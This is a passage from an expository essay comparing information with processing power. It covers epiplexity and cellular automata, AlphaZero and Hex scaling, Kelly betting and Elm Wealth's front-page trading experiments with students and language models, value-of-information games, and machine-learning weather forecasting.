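Researchers disagree about how to describe what decryption does. Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information", which they say invalidates the data processing inequality. Frey and Ethayarajh also say it violates the inequality. But Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Kawin Ethayarajh co-wrote these last two papers.

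The disagreement is about words, since nobody disputes what any predictor would achieve. Zhang and colleagues are right about the inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information and applies to decryption too. The two-symbol message disproves a similar inequality for usable information. But saying that the information already exists can also mislead, because having the letter does not improve the eavesdropper's decisions until they can decrypt it.

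### Structure and apparent randomness

Usable information is always about a particular target, such as the army's plan. Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of how much an observer could learn from a dataset, regardless of what the observer might later have to predict. They call this measure epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity".

To define it, they look for the shortest description of the data X that uses a program running within a time limit T. The program P gives a probability to every possible set of data. The description consists of the program itself and the extra bits that pick out the actual data. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes the average total length,

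|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is called time-bounded entropy, and it measures how random the data look to an observer with that time limit.

A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every toss a probability of one half. But its time-bounded entropy is high, because each toss takes another bit to record. The sequence 010101… is low on both measures. Data with many different patterns, such as pictures of animals, take a longer program to model and so have more epiplexity.

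Pseudorandom generators show how far these measures can differ from Shannon's. Such a generator uses fixed arithmetic to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. If it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator looks almost as random as coin tosses to any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. They also prove that the output has almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing in it for such an observer to learn.

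Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss on each new piece of data exceeds the final loss. Suppose the loss on six successive items is 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits. The estimate is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 bits. If the loss is instead 10 bits on the first item and 5 on the rest, the estimate is only 5 bits. Both networks end with the same loss, but the first has absorbed more from its data. If the loss never falls, as with coin tosses, the estimate is zero.

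This simpler method isn't rigorous. The other method trains a second network on examples produced by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. It gives a proper description of the trained network but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method usually gives figures several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

Epiplexity does not fully solve the problem of the general's key. A program can have the key written into it, which adds only 128 bits to its length, and the definition does not count the work of finding the key. The estimates avoid this problem because they use only trained networks.

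### Simple rules that are hard to predict

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule sets the cell's next state for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. An ideal agent that knew the rule would have no uncertainty about the result, because the starting row determines it.

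They compared three rules. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks quickly learned to predict as well as possible, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so it had maximum entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide. Its loss fell slowly during training, which gave it high epiplexity and medium entropy. Programs for the three rules are almost equally short, so program length is a poor guide to how much a limited observer can learn from the output. The result for rule 30 doesn't prove that it is unpredictable to every limited observer, since another fast method might predict what these networks could not.

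In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row. Hiding h cells leaves 2ʰ possible starting rows. The networks' loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Each hidden cell therefore added one bit of uncertainty that no amount of computing could remove, and it also multiplied the computing needed to reach the lowest possible loss.

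More computing can also reduce epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues had networks predict rule 54 after 64 steps, either directly or in 16 stages of four steps each. With little computing, the direct method did better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks grew, probably because they were learning more about the moving shapes. Above a certain amount of computing, the staged method did better and epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed all the facts about shapes and collisions. Finzi and colleagues think such drops are unusual, and that more computing will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

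The Lorenz system, a set of three equations, is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they spoil any forecast. Every 1.1 units of time, about 1.44 bits of a fixed-precision description of the system become unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the first 10 bits of the system's state after 30 such periods. An exact forecast that far ahead would require knowing the starting state to about 43 more binary digits than the forecast delivers.

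Giving the model the starting state made almost no difference to its loss or to the estimated epiplexity. But the model learned roughly where the system spends its time, a butterfly-shaped region. This shape follows from the equations but is hard to see without simulating them at length.

Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. The order makes no difference by Shannon's measure, but putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks were much better than the moves-first ones at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at chess puzzles.

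### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, all the relevant facts are available from the start. If the rules prevent endless repetition, they determine the best result each player can force from every position. An ideal player could find this result by working backwards from finished games. It would learn nothing from other people's games, except perhaps which mistakes a particular opponent tends to make.

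DeepMind's program AlphaZero, described in 2018, learned to play Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) better than any human. It was given the rules but no human games. For each position, a neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, and repeats the process with the improved network.

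Each result in these practice games follows from the rules and the program's own choices, so although the games look like experience, AlphaZero was computing consequences of what it already had. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. They argue that the computing produced the structure in those numbers. A short program could find perfect play by checking every line of play, but it would take far too long. As with rule 54, an agent with enough computing power would not need the accumulated knowledge.

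Records of human games are useful to a player with less computing. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, with a similar network trained on games by human experts. The network trained on human games was better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Computing was therefore a substitute for human games. It is a complement to the rules, because AlphaZero could not have started without them. If the rules it was given had been slightly wrong, more computing would have made it better at the wrong game.

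Self-taught programs are still far from ideal players, even though AlphaZero's play was superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a strong Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It had trained against a copy of KataGo and found a type of position that KataGo misjudged, and this information about its opponent was enough to make up for much weaker general play.

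### Exchanging training for search

A program like AlphaZero can use computation during training or while choosing a move. Andy Jones measured how far one can replace the other in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

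On the largest board, an agent trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well using about one fifteenth as much during play. This trade-off held until the agent's search was down to a single position. With the same search settings, an agent with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of its games. The computing needed for perfect play increased about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

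Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), trained similar agents on Connect Four and Pentago and also found that strength increased smoothly with computing power and network size. Their main results concern training, so they support Jones's findings about how strength grows more than the rate at which he found training and search can substitute for each other.

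Jones's agents all had the same information, since they all knew the rules. But a trained network stores the results of past computation, and someone could copy it to an agent that had done none of the training. For that agent, the network would work much like the hint for the safe. It would contain nothing that the rules didn't already imply, but it could replace a great deal of search. The copied network can therefore count as information or as processing power, depending on whether we treat it as a message or as part of the agent.

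### Measuring information without an observer

Every measure of information used here assumes something about the observer's processing power. Mutual information assumes it is unlimited, usable information depends on the family 𝒱, and epiplexity depends on the time limit T. So we can't measure how much a limited agent can learn from a message without specifying the agent's processing power.

Even with a fixed computing limit, the amount of information depends on how entropy is defined, and researchers have defined it in several ways for observers with limited computing power. *Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whose definition is based on how far an efficient program can compress data that another efficient program must recover. A later definition is based on whether any efficient test can distinguish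 the data from data with more entropy. The two definitions give different results in at least one theoretical setting.

We can still define the value of information, because we only have to specify which message an agent receives, not how much information the message contains.

Shannon's measure also still gives a well-defined limit, although it is easy to misstate. Usable information can exceed mutual information when the predictors are limited, although Zhang and colleagues say it is lower for the limited families that researchers usually work with. Suppose an input reveals how a fair coin fell, and every predictor in 𝒱 must give a probability of 99% to either heads or tails. Without the input, the best average loss is about 3.33 bits. With it, the loss is about 0.01 bits. The usable information is therefore about 3.3 bits, more than the 1 bit of mutual information, because these predictors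 do so badly without the input.

No predictor can have an average loss below Shannon's measure, H(Y|X), however much computing it uses. Even a superintelligent agent could not decrypt a one-time-pad message without the key, or recover the hidden cells of a cellular automaton when several starting rows would produce the same result. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) makes a similar point about physics experiments, where later analysis cannot recover information that the detectors failed to capture.

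But the limit does not measure how much computing an agent needs to reach it. The rules of Go leave no uncertainty about the result of perfect play from any position, so the limit is 0 bits for both a beginner and AlphaZero.

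## Betting on tomorrow's news: accurate information in unequal hands

We usually can't work out what a message is worth from the number of bits in it, but in one kind of betting we can. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The two teams are equally matched, so a bet on the winner doubles the stake. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on every game, and the money doubles each time.

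Now suppose the line is noisy and the wire is right only 60% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, because each bet returns 1.2 times the stake on average. But that average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and a gambler who keeps betting everything will sooner or later lose it all. Kelly therefore asked which stake makes the money grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money each time and wins with probability q, wealth grows at a rate of

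G = q · log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − f)

bits per bet, where one bit of growth is a doubling. The best stake is f = 2q − 1.

Betting on a wire that is right 60% of the time is like betting at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best stake is 20% of the gambler's wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.029 bits per toss, enough to double the money about every 34 tosses. This rate equals the mutual information between the wire's report and the result, because the result of an even contest has 1 bit of uncertainty and the report leaves 0.971 bits of it. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the general result that, in races with any number of horses, a tip raises the best possible growth rate by exactly the mutual information.

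For a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, growth equals the gain in expected utility, so the mutual information is the value of the tip in Howard's sense. This value depends on the gambler as well as the tip, because it assumes that the gambler always stakes the right amount. A gambler who knows the same odds but stakes half of their wealth on every toss has a growth rate of −0.049 bits. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, $25 would become about $187 at the 20% stake and 84 cents at the 50% stake.

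The table compares the two gamblers at several levels of accuracy, assuming that neither bets without a tip.

| Accuracy of the tip | Always stakes half | Stakes the best fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.049 | 0.029 |
| 80% | 0.268 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.426 | 0.531 |

A tip that is right 60% of the time helps a gambler who stakes skillfully and harms one who always stakes half their money, so here the tip and skill in staking are complements. Improving the tip from 60% to 80% adds 0.317 bits for the gambler who always stakes half and 0.249 for the skilled one, because half is far too much to stake on a 60% tip but close to the best stake on an 80% tip. Over that range, the tip and skill are substitutes. Between 80% and 90%, they are complements again.

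Kelly's result also depends on the betting rules. It still holds if the odds don't match the true chances, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. But if a winning dollar earns only 60 cents, a bet on a 60% tip loses 4 cents per dollar on average, so the gambler should not bet, and the tip's 0.029 bits are worth nothing. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but never reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar every time. At even odds, a 60% tip earns him an average of 20 cents a week and a perfect tip earns him a dollar, five times as much, although the perfect tip contains 34 times as many bits.

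### Knowing the odds and going bust

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could keep their winnings up to a limit of $250, which they learned about only when they came close to it.

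Simulations showed that a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money would reach the limit about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. The average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for a sensible constant stake. The average bet was within that range, at 15% of the player's money, but players swung between betting far too little and far too much. Eighteen people bet everything on a single toss. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, even though three quarters of those asked afterwards said they believed the coin favoured heads.

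The players already had all the information they needed to play this game well. A short formula gave the best long-run strategy, but only five of them had heard of it, and two of those five still did badly.

### The Crystal Ball Challenge

Betting on markets is harder than betting on coin flips because the bettor also has to work out the odds. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, once suggested that an investor who got the news a day early would go bust within a year. Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, tested the idea in November 2023 with 118 young adults trained in finance, most of them graduate students at selective American universities. The firm's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the results.

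Each player received $50 and saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with any mention of that day's market prices blacked out. A player who saw Wednesday's paper could trade at Monday's closing prices, about 36 hours before the paper came out, and the position closed at Tuesday's closing prices. Players could bet on a rise or a fall in American shares and long-term government bonds, with positions of up to 50 times their capital in each market. At that maximum, a 2% move against them would wipe them out. Elm Wealth paid them whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

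The average gain was 3.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. It would have been zero if the players who went bust had been required to pay their debts. About 45% of the players lost money, including the 16% who went bust, while 20% reached the $100 limit. They got the direction right in 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They did better with bonds (56%) than with shares (48%), but traded shares more often and staked more on them. The size of their stakes was unrelated to how likely they were to be right.

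Elm Wealth also invited five very experienced traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a large bank. They got the direction right 63% of the time, and all of them made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. They skipped about a third of the trades and bet heavily on a few.

The traders had the same front pages as the students, so their better results suggest that the pages contained more information than the students could use. For example, journalists may call a mixed employment report "weak" because bond prices rose after it came out. A reader who knows this habit can partly infer the blacked-out prices from the wording.

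But five people made only about 100 trades between them, all on the same 15 days, and they played unsupervised. The two average gains are also not quite comparable, because the students' gains counted only up to a doubling of their money, whereas one of the traders finished with 5.6 times the starting sum.

The choice of days matters too. All 15 came from the more volatile half of trading days. A third had employment reports and a third had US Federal Reserve announcements. The students predicted bonds correctly 58% of the time on days with these reports or announcements, and only 50% of the time on the others. An ordinary front page might therefore be worth much less.

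Elm Wealth recalculated the results twice to separate prediction errors from errors in stake size. It first kept the students' predictions but fixed their stakes at six times capital for shares and eight times for bonds. It then kept those stakes and replaced the predictions with a simple rule, such as betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation. The rule was right 58% of the time for shares and 64% for bonds.

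| | Students' stakes | Constant stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 3.2% gain | 10% gain |
| Rule's predictions | Not calculated | 140% gain |

With constant stakes, none of the students would have gone bust, but their average gain would have risen by only about 7 percentage points. Better predictions then added 130 points. Elm Wealth reports the rule's results only for the same 15 days, so part of the rule's success may be luck. Because one cell is missing, we can't calculate the interaction term.

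Elm Wealth attributes the traders' success mostly to their stakes. The table only partly supports that view, because better stakes did little for people who were right only 51.5% of the time. But constant stakes leave out the traders' ability to bet more when they had reason to be confident. That takes skill in both prediction and staking, so the traders' advantage doesn't divide neatly into the two.

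How much an investor should pay for the front pages depends on the same skills. Elm Wealth estimates that a typically cautious investor who predicts the direction of prices correctly 60% of the time should pay at most 21% of their wealth for 15 of these pages. An investor who does no better than chance should pay nothing. At the other extreme, six people replayed a free online version until they had learned all the price movements, then bet the maximum on each and multiplied their money by 70,575.

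### Language models and the same front pages

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports how four language models played the game. Each played ten rounds on the text of the same 15 front pages, starting with an imaginary $1 million. The firm then tested versions of three of these models that were built to reason more extensively. Finally, it told the models to read a book by Haghani and James White on stake size before they played. The table gives the share of correct predictions and the average final wealth.

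| | Standard model | Stronger reasoning | After the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 61%, $2.59m | 68%, $3.34m | 65%, $1.37m |
| ChatGPT | 54%, $1.47m | 63%, $2.76m | 62%, $1.20m |
| Gemini | 42%, $0.49m | 55%, $0.53m | 58%, $1.30m |
| Grok | 49%, $0.97m | Not available | 47%, $1.12m |

The last column uses the stronger versions, except for Grok. The standard models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast.

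Stronger reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points with no new information. But Gemini still lost almost half its money, even though its average daily return rose from 1% to 8.3%. Its stakes were so large that its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53%. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day. After the book, Gemini's accuracy was about the same, but its average position in shares fell from 14.6 times capital to 3.3 times, and it made money.

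Claude and ChatGPT made less money after the book, but they didn't necessarily play worse. Elm Wealth had told the models to act for a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their savings at stake. It judged that both had taken far too much risk for such a person before the book, and that the book may have made them slightly too cautious. All four models could explain Kelly's formula and use it to bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to shares and bonds.

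These results come from one firm's own test, and ten rounds on the same 15 days provide less evidence than 150 separate days would. The days also predate the models, so a model might have recognised a famous day and remembered how prices moved. Elm Wealth told the models to use only general knowledge and checked the reasoning of all but Grok for signs of cheating.

### When others know what an agent knows

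Kelly's gambler profits because the wire is private. If the bookmakers had it too, they would change the odds before the gambler could bet. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, examined the difference between private and public information in a simple economy. Next year each person will have 200 units of corn if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out only after a good harvest or only after a bad one.

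If only one person knows that the harvest will be good, they can sell their bad-harvest claims, which will turn out to be worthless, and buy enough good-harvest claims to end up with 333 units instead of 200. But if everyone hears the news, nobody will buy the bad-harvest claims, and everyone ends up with the same corn as before. The news is worth nothing to the community as a whole unless people can still change what they produce.

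Public news can even do harm. Suppose two farmers have fields in different valleys. Next year one will harvest 100 sacks and the other none, and each has an equal chance of the good harvest. If they agree now to share, each is sure of 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. When utility is the square root of the number of sacks, sharing gives each farmer √50, or about 7.1, while the early forecast gives each an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Hirshleifer concludes that cautious people in this position would pay to keep the news secret until they had traded.

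Receiving information that no one else has can also harm an agent if others know the agent received it. Suppose Ana and Ben sell ice cream and must each choose one of two beaches. Tomorrow one beach will be crowded and the other empty, and each is equally likely to be the crowded one. A lone seller on the crowded beach earns 6, but if both go there, they compete and earn 2 each. A seller on the empty beach earns nothing. Ana chooses first, and Ben sees her choice before making his own.

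If neither knows which beach will be crowded, Ben goes to the beach that Ana didn't choose. That gives him an expected payoff of 3, whereas following her would give him 1. If Ana finds out and Ben knows that she has, he follows her, because she will certainly choose the crowded beach.

| | Ana earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows | 3 | 3 |
| Ana knows, and Ben is unaware of it | 6 | 0 |
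| Ana knows, and Ben knows that she does | 2 | 2 |

Ana gains 3 if she secretly learns where the crowd will be, but loses 1 if Ben knows she has learned it. Promising to ignore the information and toss a coin wouldn't help, because once she has the information she has no reason to keep the promise, and Ben can work that out.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that each act has the same payoff in each state of the world whether or not the agent looks first. Here, going to the crowded beach has a payoff of 6 if Ben doesn't know that Ana has looked and 2 if he does. If Ana looks in secret, Ben's behaviour doesn't change, so the theorem applies and the information helps her.

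Harm to both players is only one possible result. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that information can benefit every player, only the player who receives it, or only a player who doesn't. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. In the auction experiment in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, bidders who didn't know how much the others valued the prize made larger profits than bidders who did.

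An outsider can exploit these effects. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven" who isn't playing a game but knows something relevant to it. The paper measures the value of the maven's information by the outcomes the maven can bring about by passing it to the players. In the beach game, if a maven was about to tell Ana openly where the crowd would be, the maven could charge either seller up to 1 to stay silent.

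### When others know how well an agent reasons

Greater processing power can hurt Ana in the same way. Suppose both sellers have the same weather records and bus timetables, and a proper analysis of them would show which beach will be crowded. If only Ana can do the analysis, and Ben knows it, he follows her and she again earns 2 instead of 3, even though she has received no information that Ben lacks. Hirshleifer's categories cover this case too, since he counts the millionth digit of pi as something to discover, along with the properties of materials and the laws of physics.

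An agent can also be worse off for being able to predict what others will do. Suppose two firms each demand either a large or a modest share of a contract. If one demands a large share and the other a modest one, they get 3 and 1 respectively. If both make modest demands, they get 2 each, and if both make large demands, the deal collapses and they get nothing. Now suppose the first firm can predict its rival's demand perfectly before making its own, and the rival knows this. The rival will demand a large share, because it knows that the first firm will predict this and make a modest demand to get 1 instead of 0. Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues describe the same problem in games that favour whoever moves first, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second.

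How much the first firm loses depends on what would have happened if it couldn't predict. In that case, there are three equilibria, meaning patterns of play in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own choice. The first firm gets 3 in one of them and 1 in another. In the third, each firm picks at random and the first firm expects 1.5. Being able to predict therefore lowers its payoff by 2, 0 or 0.5. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) makes the general point that when a game has several equilibria, there may be no single correct way to compare play before and after a change in what a player knows.

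Bassan and colleagues find that information can't do this kind of harm in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, as long as the players share beliefs. Betting against a bookmaker is close to this case. A bookmaker who discovers the gambler's wire can worsen the odds or refuse the bets, and the gambler loses the profit from the wire. But the gambler can always stop betting, and so ends up no worse off than someone without a wire who doesn't bet.

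In other games, an agent would sometimes like to prove that it doesn't know something. This can be easy with information, since Ana could hand Ben the sealed envelope with the crowd's future location inside. It is harder with processing power, because an agent with the weather records and the ability to analyse them can't easily prove that it hasn't done so. Ben may then follow it to the beach even when it chose at random.

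## Weather and pinball: measurement error against model error

Unlike a rival ice cream seller, the weather doesn't change its behavior because someone has predicted it, so forecasting is a simpler setting for comparing information with processing power. A forecast can go wrong because it starts from an inaccurate description of today's atmosphere, which is an error of information, or because its model misrepresents how the atmosphere changes, which is an error of processing.

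Like the Lorenz system, the weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, it will be 2^(t/d) times as large after t days. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. With a perfect model, it therefore stays useful for

T = d · log₂(tolerable error / starting error)

days. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, put the doubling time for the atmosphere at roughly one day. If the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, the forecast lasts about 10 days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends it to about 13.3 days. Every further tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 doubling times.

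Real models also add errors at every step, and these errors grow too. Over a long forecast, they have much the same effect as a larger starting error. Suppose the measurement error is 1 unit, the model's errors have the same effect as another unit of starting error, and the user can tolerate an error of 1,000 units. The table shows how long the forecast stays within that limit if errors double daily.

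| | Model error of 1 | Model error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error of 1 | 8.97 days | 9.83 days |
| Measurement error of 0.1 | 9.83 days | 12.29 days |

Reducing either error alone tenfold extends the forecast by 0.86 days, because the other error still limits it. Reducing both extends it by 3.32 days. The interaction term, which is the gain beyond the two separate gains combined, is 1.60 days, so better measurements and better models are complements on this scale. Even a perfect model would extend the first forecast only to 9.97 days, and more computing would then add nothing until the measurements improved.

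### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for the best starting states without changing the model. They used GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It forecasts further ahead by running repeatedly on its own predictions. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

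They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state at 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with what happened next. They then calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error, changed all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They first fitted two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time to 14 days.

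The new starting states reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting period to 32 days. These forecasts still showed some skill at 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness until 27.5 days, whereas the traditional estimate of the limit is about two weeks. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the typical errors in such states.

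No forecaster could use this method in real time, because it requires knowing the weather for the following weeks. A starting state fitted to that weather can contain information about the future, a little like the investors who replayed the same front pages until they knew how prices would move. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all 732 changes to the original starting states. A forecaster could apply a fixed change like this without hindsight, but it reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each case.

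The fitted states may also contain errors that offset GraphCast's own. To check for this, the researchers gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. Its average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse.

This suggests that the fitted states contain both real corrections to the estimate of the atmosphere and adjustments that compensate for GraphCast's faults. But we can't treat the 21% as the share that is real, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting times and omits some of its variables, so it may not have received all of the real correction.

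### Trying to tell the two errors apart

In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to divide the error between its two sources. Forecasters have faced this problem for decades. Some operational systems divide the error by assuming that the two kinds differ in size across the map or in how long they persist, which helps only if the assumption is right. The two kinds also mix, because forecast centres estimate the current state by combining observations with an earlier forecast. Where observations are sparse, the model's errors end up in the starting state.

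This time they left the starting state alone and changed the model. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they again used hindsight to add a small correction to GraphCast's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state, which has 10.8 million adjustable numbers.

They then changed both together. The table shows the average reduction in error over the whole ten days.

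| | Model unchanged | Model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| State unchanged | 0% | 76% |
| State corrected | 79% | 80% |

Correcting the state is worth 79 percentage points if the model stays the same, but only 4 if the researchers can correct the model too. The interaction term is −75 points, so the two corrections are very close substitutes. A Shapley split would credit 41.5 points to the state and 38.5 to the model, but a forecaster couldn't tell from those figures where the original error lay.

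Vonich and Hakim also varied how strongly their method favoured one correction over the other. Across 11 settings, from almost all model correction to almost all state correction, the error fell by between 74% and 80%. Many different explanations of the error therefore fit the weather about equally well, and we can't tell which is right from the accuracy of GraphCast's forecasts.

The results are very different when two corrections are fitted jointly and then tested separately. At one setting, the two together reduced the error by 79%, but their separate reductions added up to only 41%. The interaction term is now +38 points, which makes them complements. These figures use a different measure of error from the table, but the sign changes mainly because the comparison is different. For the table, the researchers found the best correction for each situation, whereas here they tested each correction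 alone without refitting it.

The researchers used Pangu-Weather to get more evidence about which correction was right. At each step, they used GraphCast to find a possible change to the state and a possible change to GraphCast's weights. If the new state improved both models' forecasts, they kept it. If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and changed the weights instead. If it improved only Pangu-Weather's or neither, they changed nothing. A state that improves the forecasts of two differently built models is more likely to be closer to the real atmosphere than one that helps only the model used to find it.

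The table shows how much the resulting starting states reduced each model's error without any correction to GraphCast's weights.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models, calculated from unrounded figures, fell from 64 percentage points to 10. GraphCast lost little overall, because the state and model corrections together still reduced its error by 75%. Vonich and Hakim infer that the check shifted compensation for GraphCast's faults from the starting state to the model correction.

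That seems likely, but the smaller gap is partly a result of the method. The researchers used Pangu-Weather's errors on these same dates to decide which states to keep, so its improvement on those dates isn't an independent test. A third model or separate observations would be a better test. The two models may also share errors that this check would not detect, and both are compared here with ERA5, which has its own errors.

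Applied to the original starting states, the model correction improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse on day five, so we can't read it as a list of GraphCast's faults either. It may correct faults that appear only in particular weather, or it may just fit the answers the researchers already had. Allowing a separate correction for each day reduced the error by 87%, but it also gave the researchers more room to fit the answers. They now say this problem casts doubt on their earlier claim that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

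We can therefore measure how much a forecast improves when both the estimate of the state and the model may change, but not how much of the original error came from each. Forecasts from one model give only the total error. Dividing it between the two sources requires an assumption about the errors or evidence from outside that model.

### Swapping the starting states

A more direct approach is to give the same model two different starting states, neither chosen with hindsight. Gupta and colleagues did this with HealDA, a neural network that estimates the state of the atmosphere from 24 hours of observations. HealDA takes less than a second on one graphics processor, while a comparable step at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts takes about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes. But HealDA's estimates are less accurate. Gupta and colleagues judge that learned systems of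 this kind have about twice the error of ERA5.

Three existing forecast models were run from both HealDA and ERA5 starting states. Errors grew at nearly the same rate from either start, and the main effect of HealDA's poorer starting states was that errors reached a given size sooner. FourCastNet3 lost about 12 to 18 hours of useful forecast, Aurora about 12, and FengWu about 18 to 24. This roughly fits the horizon formula, under which doubling the starting error should shorten the useful forecast by one doubling time, or about a day.

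The comparison is more convincing because the researchers scored both sets of forecasts the same way. They found that small differences in scoring can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, which is as large as the effect they were measuring.

They conclude that estimating the starting state and forecasting from it can be "cleanly decoupled". This is true in that engineers can develop the two parts separately and then connect them, but it doesn't make their values separable. Gupta and colleagues write the final error as the starting error multiplied by a growth factor, and treat a worse model as one in which errors grow faster.

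Suppose errors double every day in a good model and every 0.8 days in a poor one. Halving the starting error from 2 units to 1 reduces the error on day five by 32 units in the good model and 76 in the poor one, so by this measure a better start and a better model are substitutes. But the same improvement extends the useful forecast by a full day in the good model and only 0.8 days in the poor one, so by that measure they are complements. If we measure the logarithm of the error on day five, the two effects are separable, because halving the starting error lowers the logarithm by the same amount in both models. Which measure matters depends on what the forecast is for.

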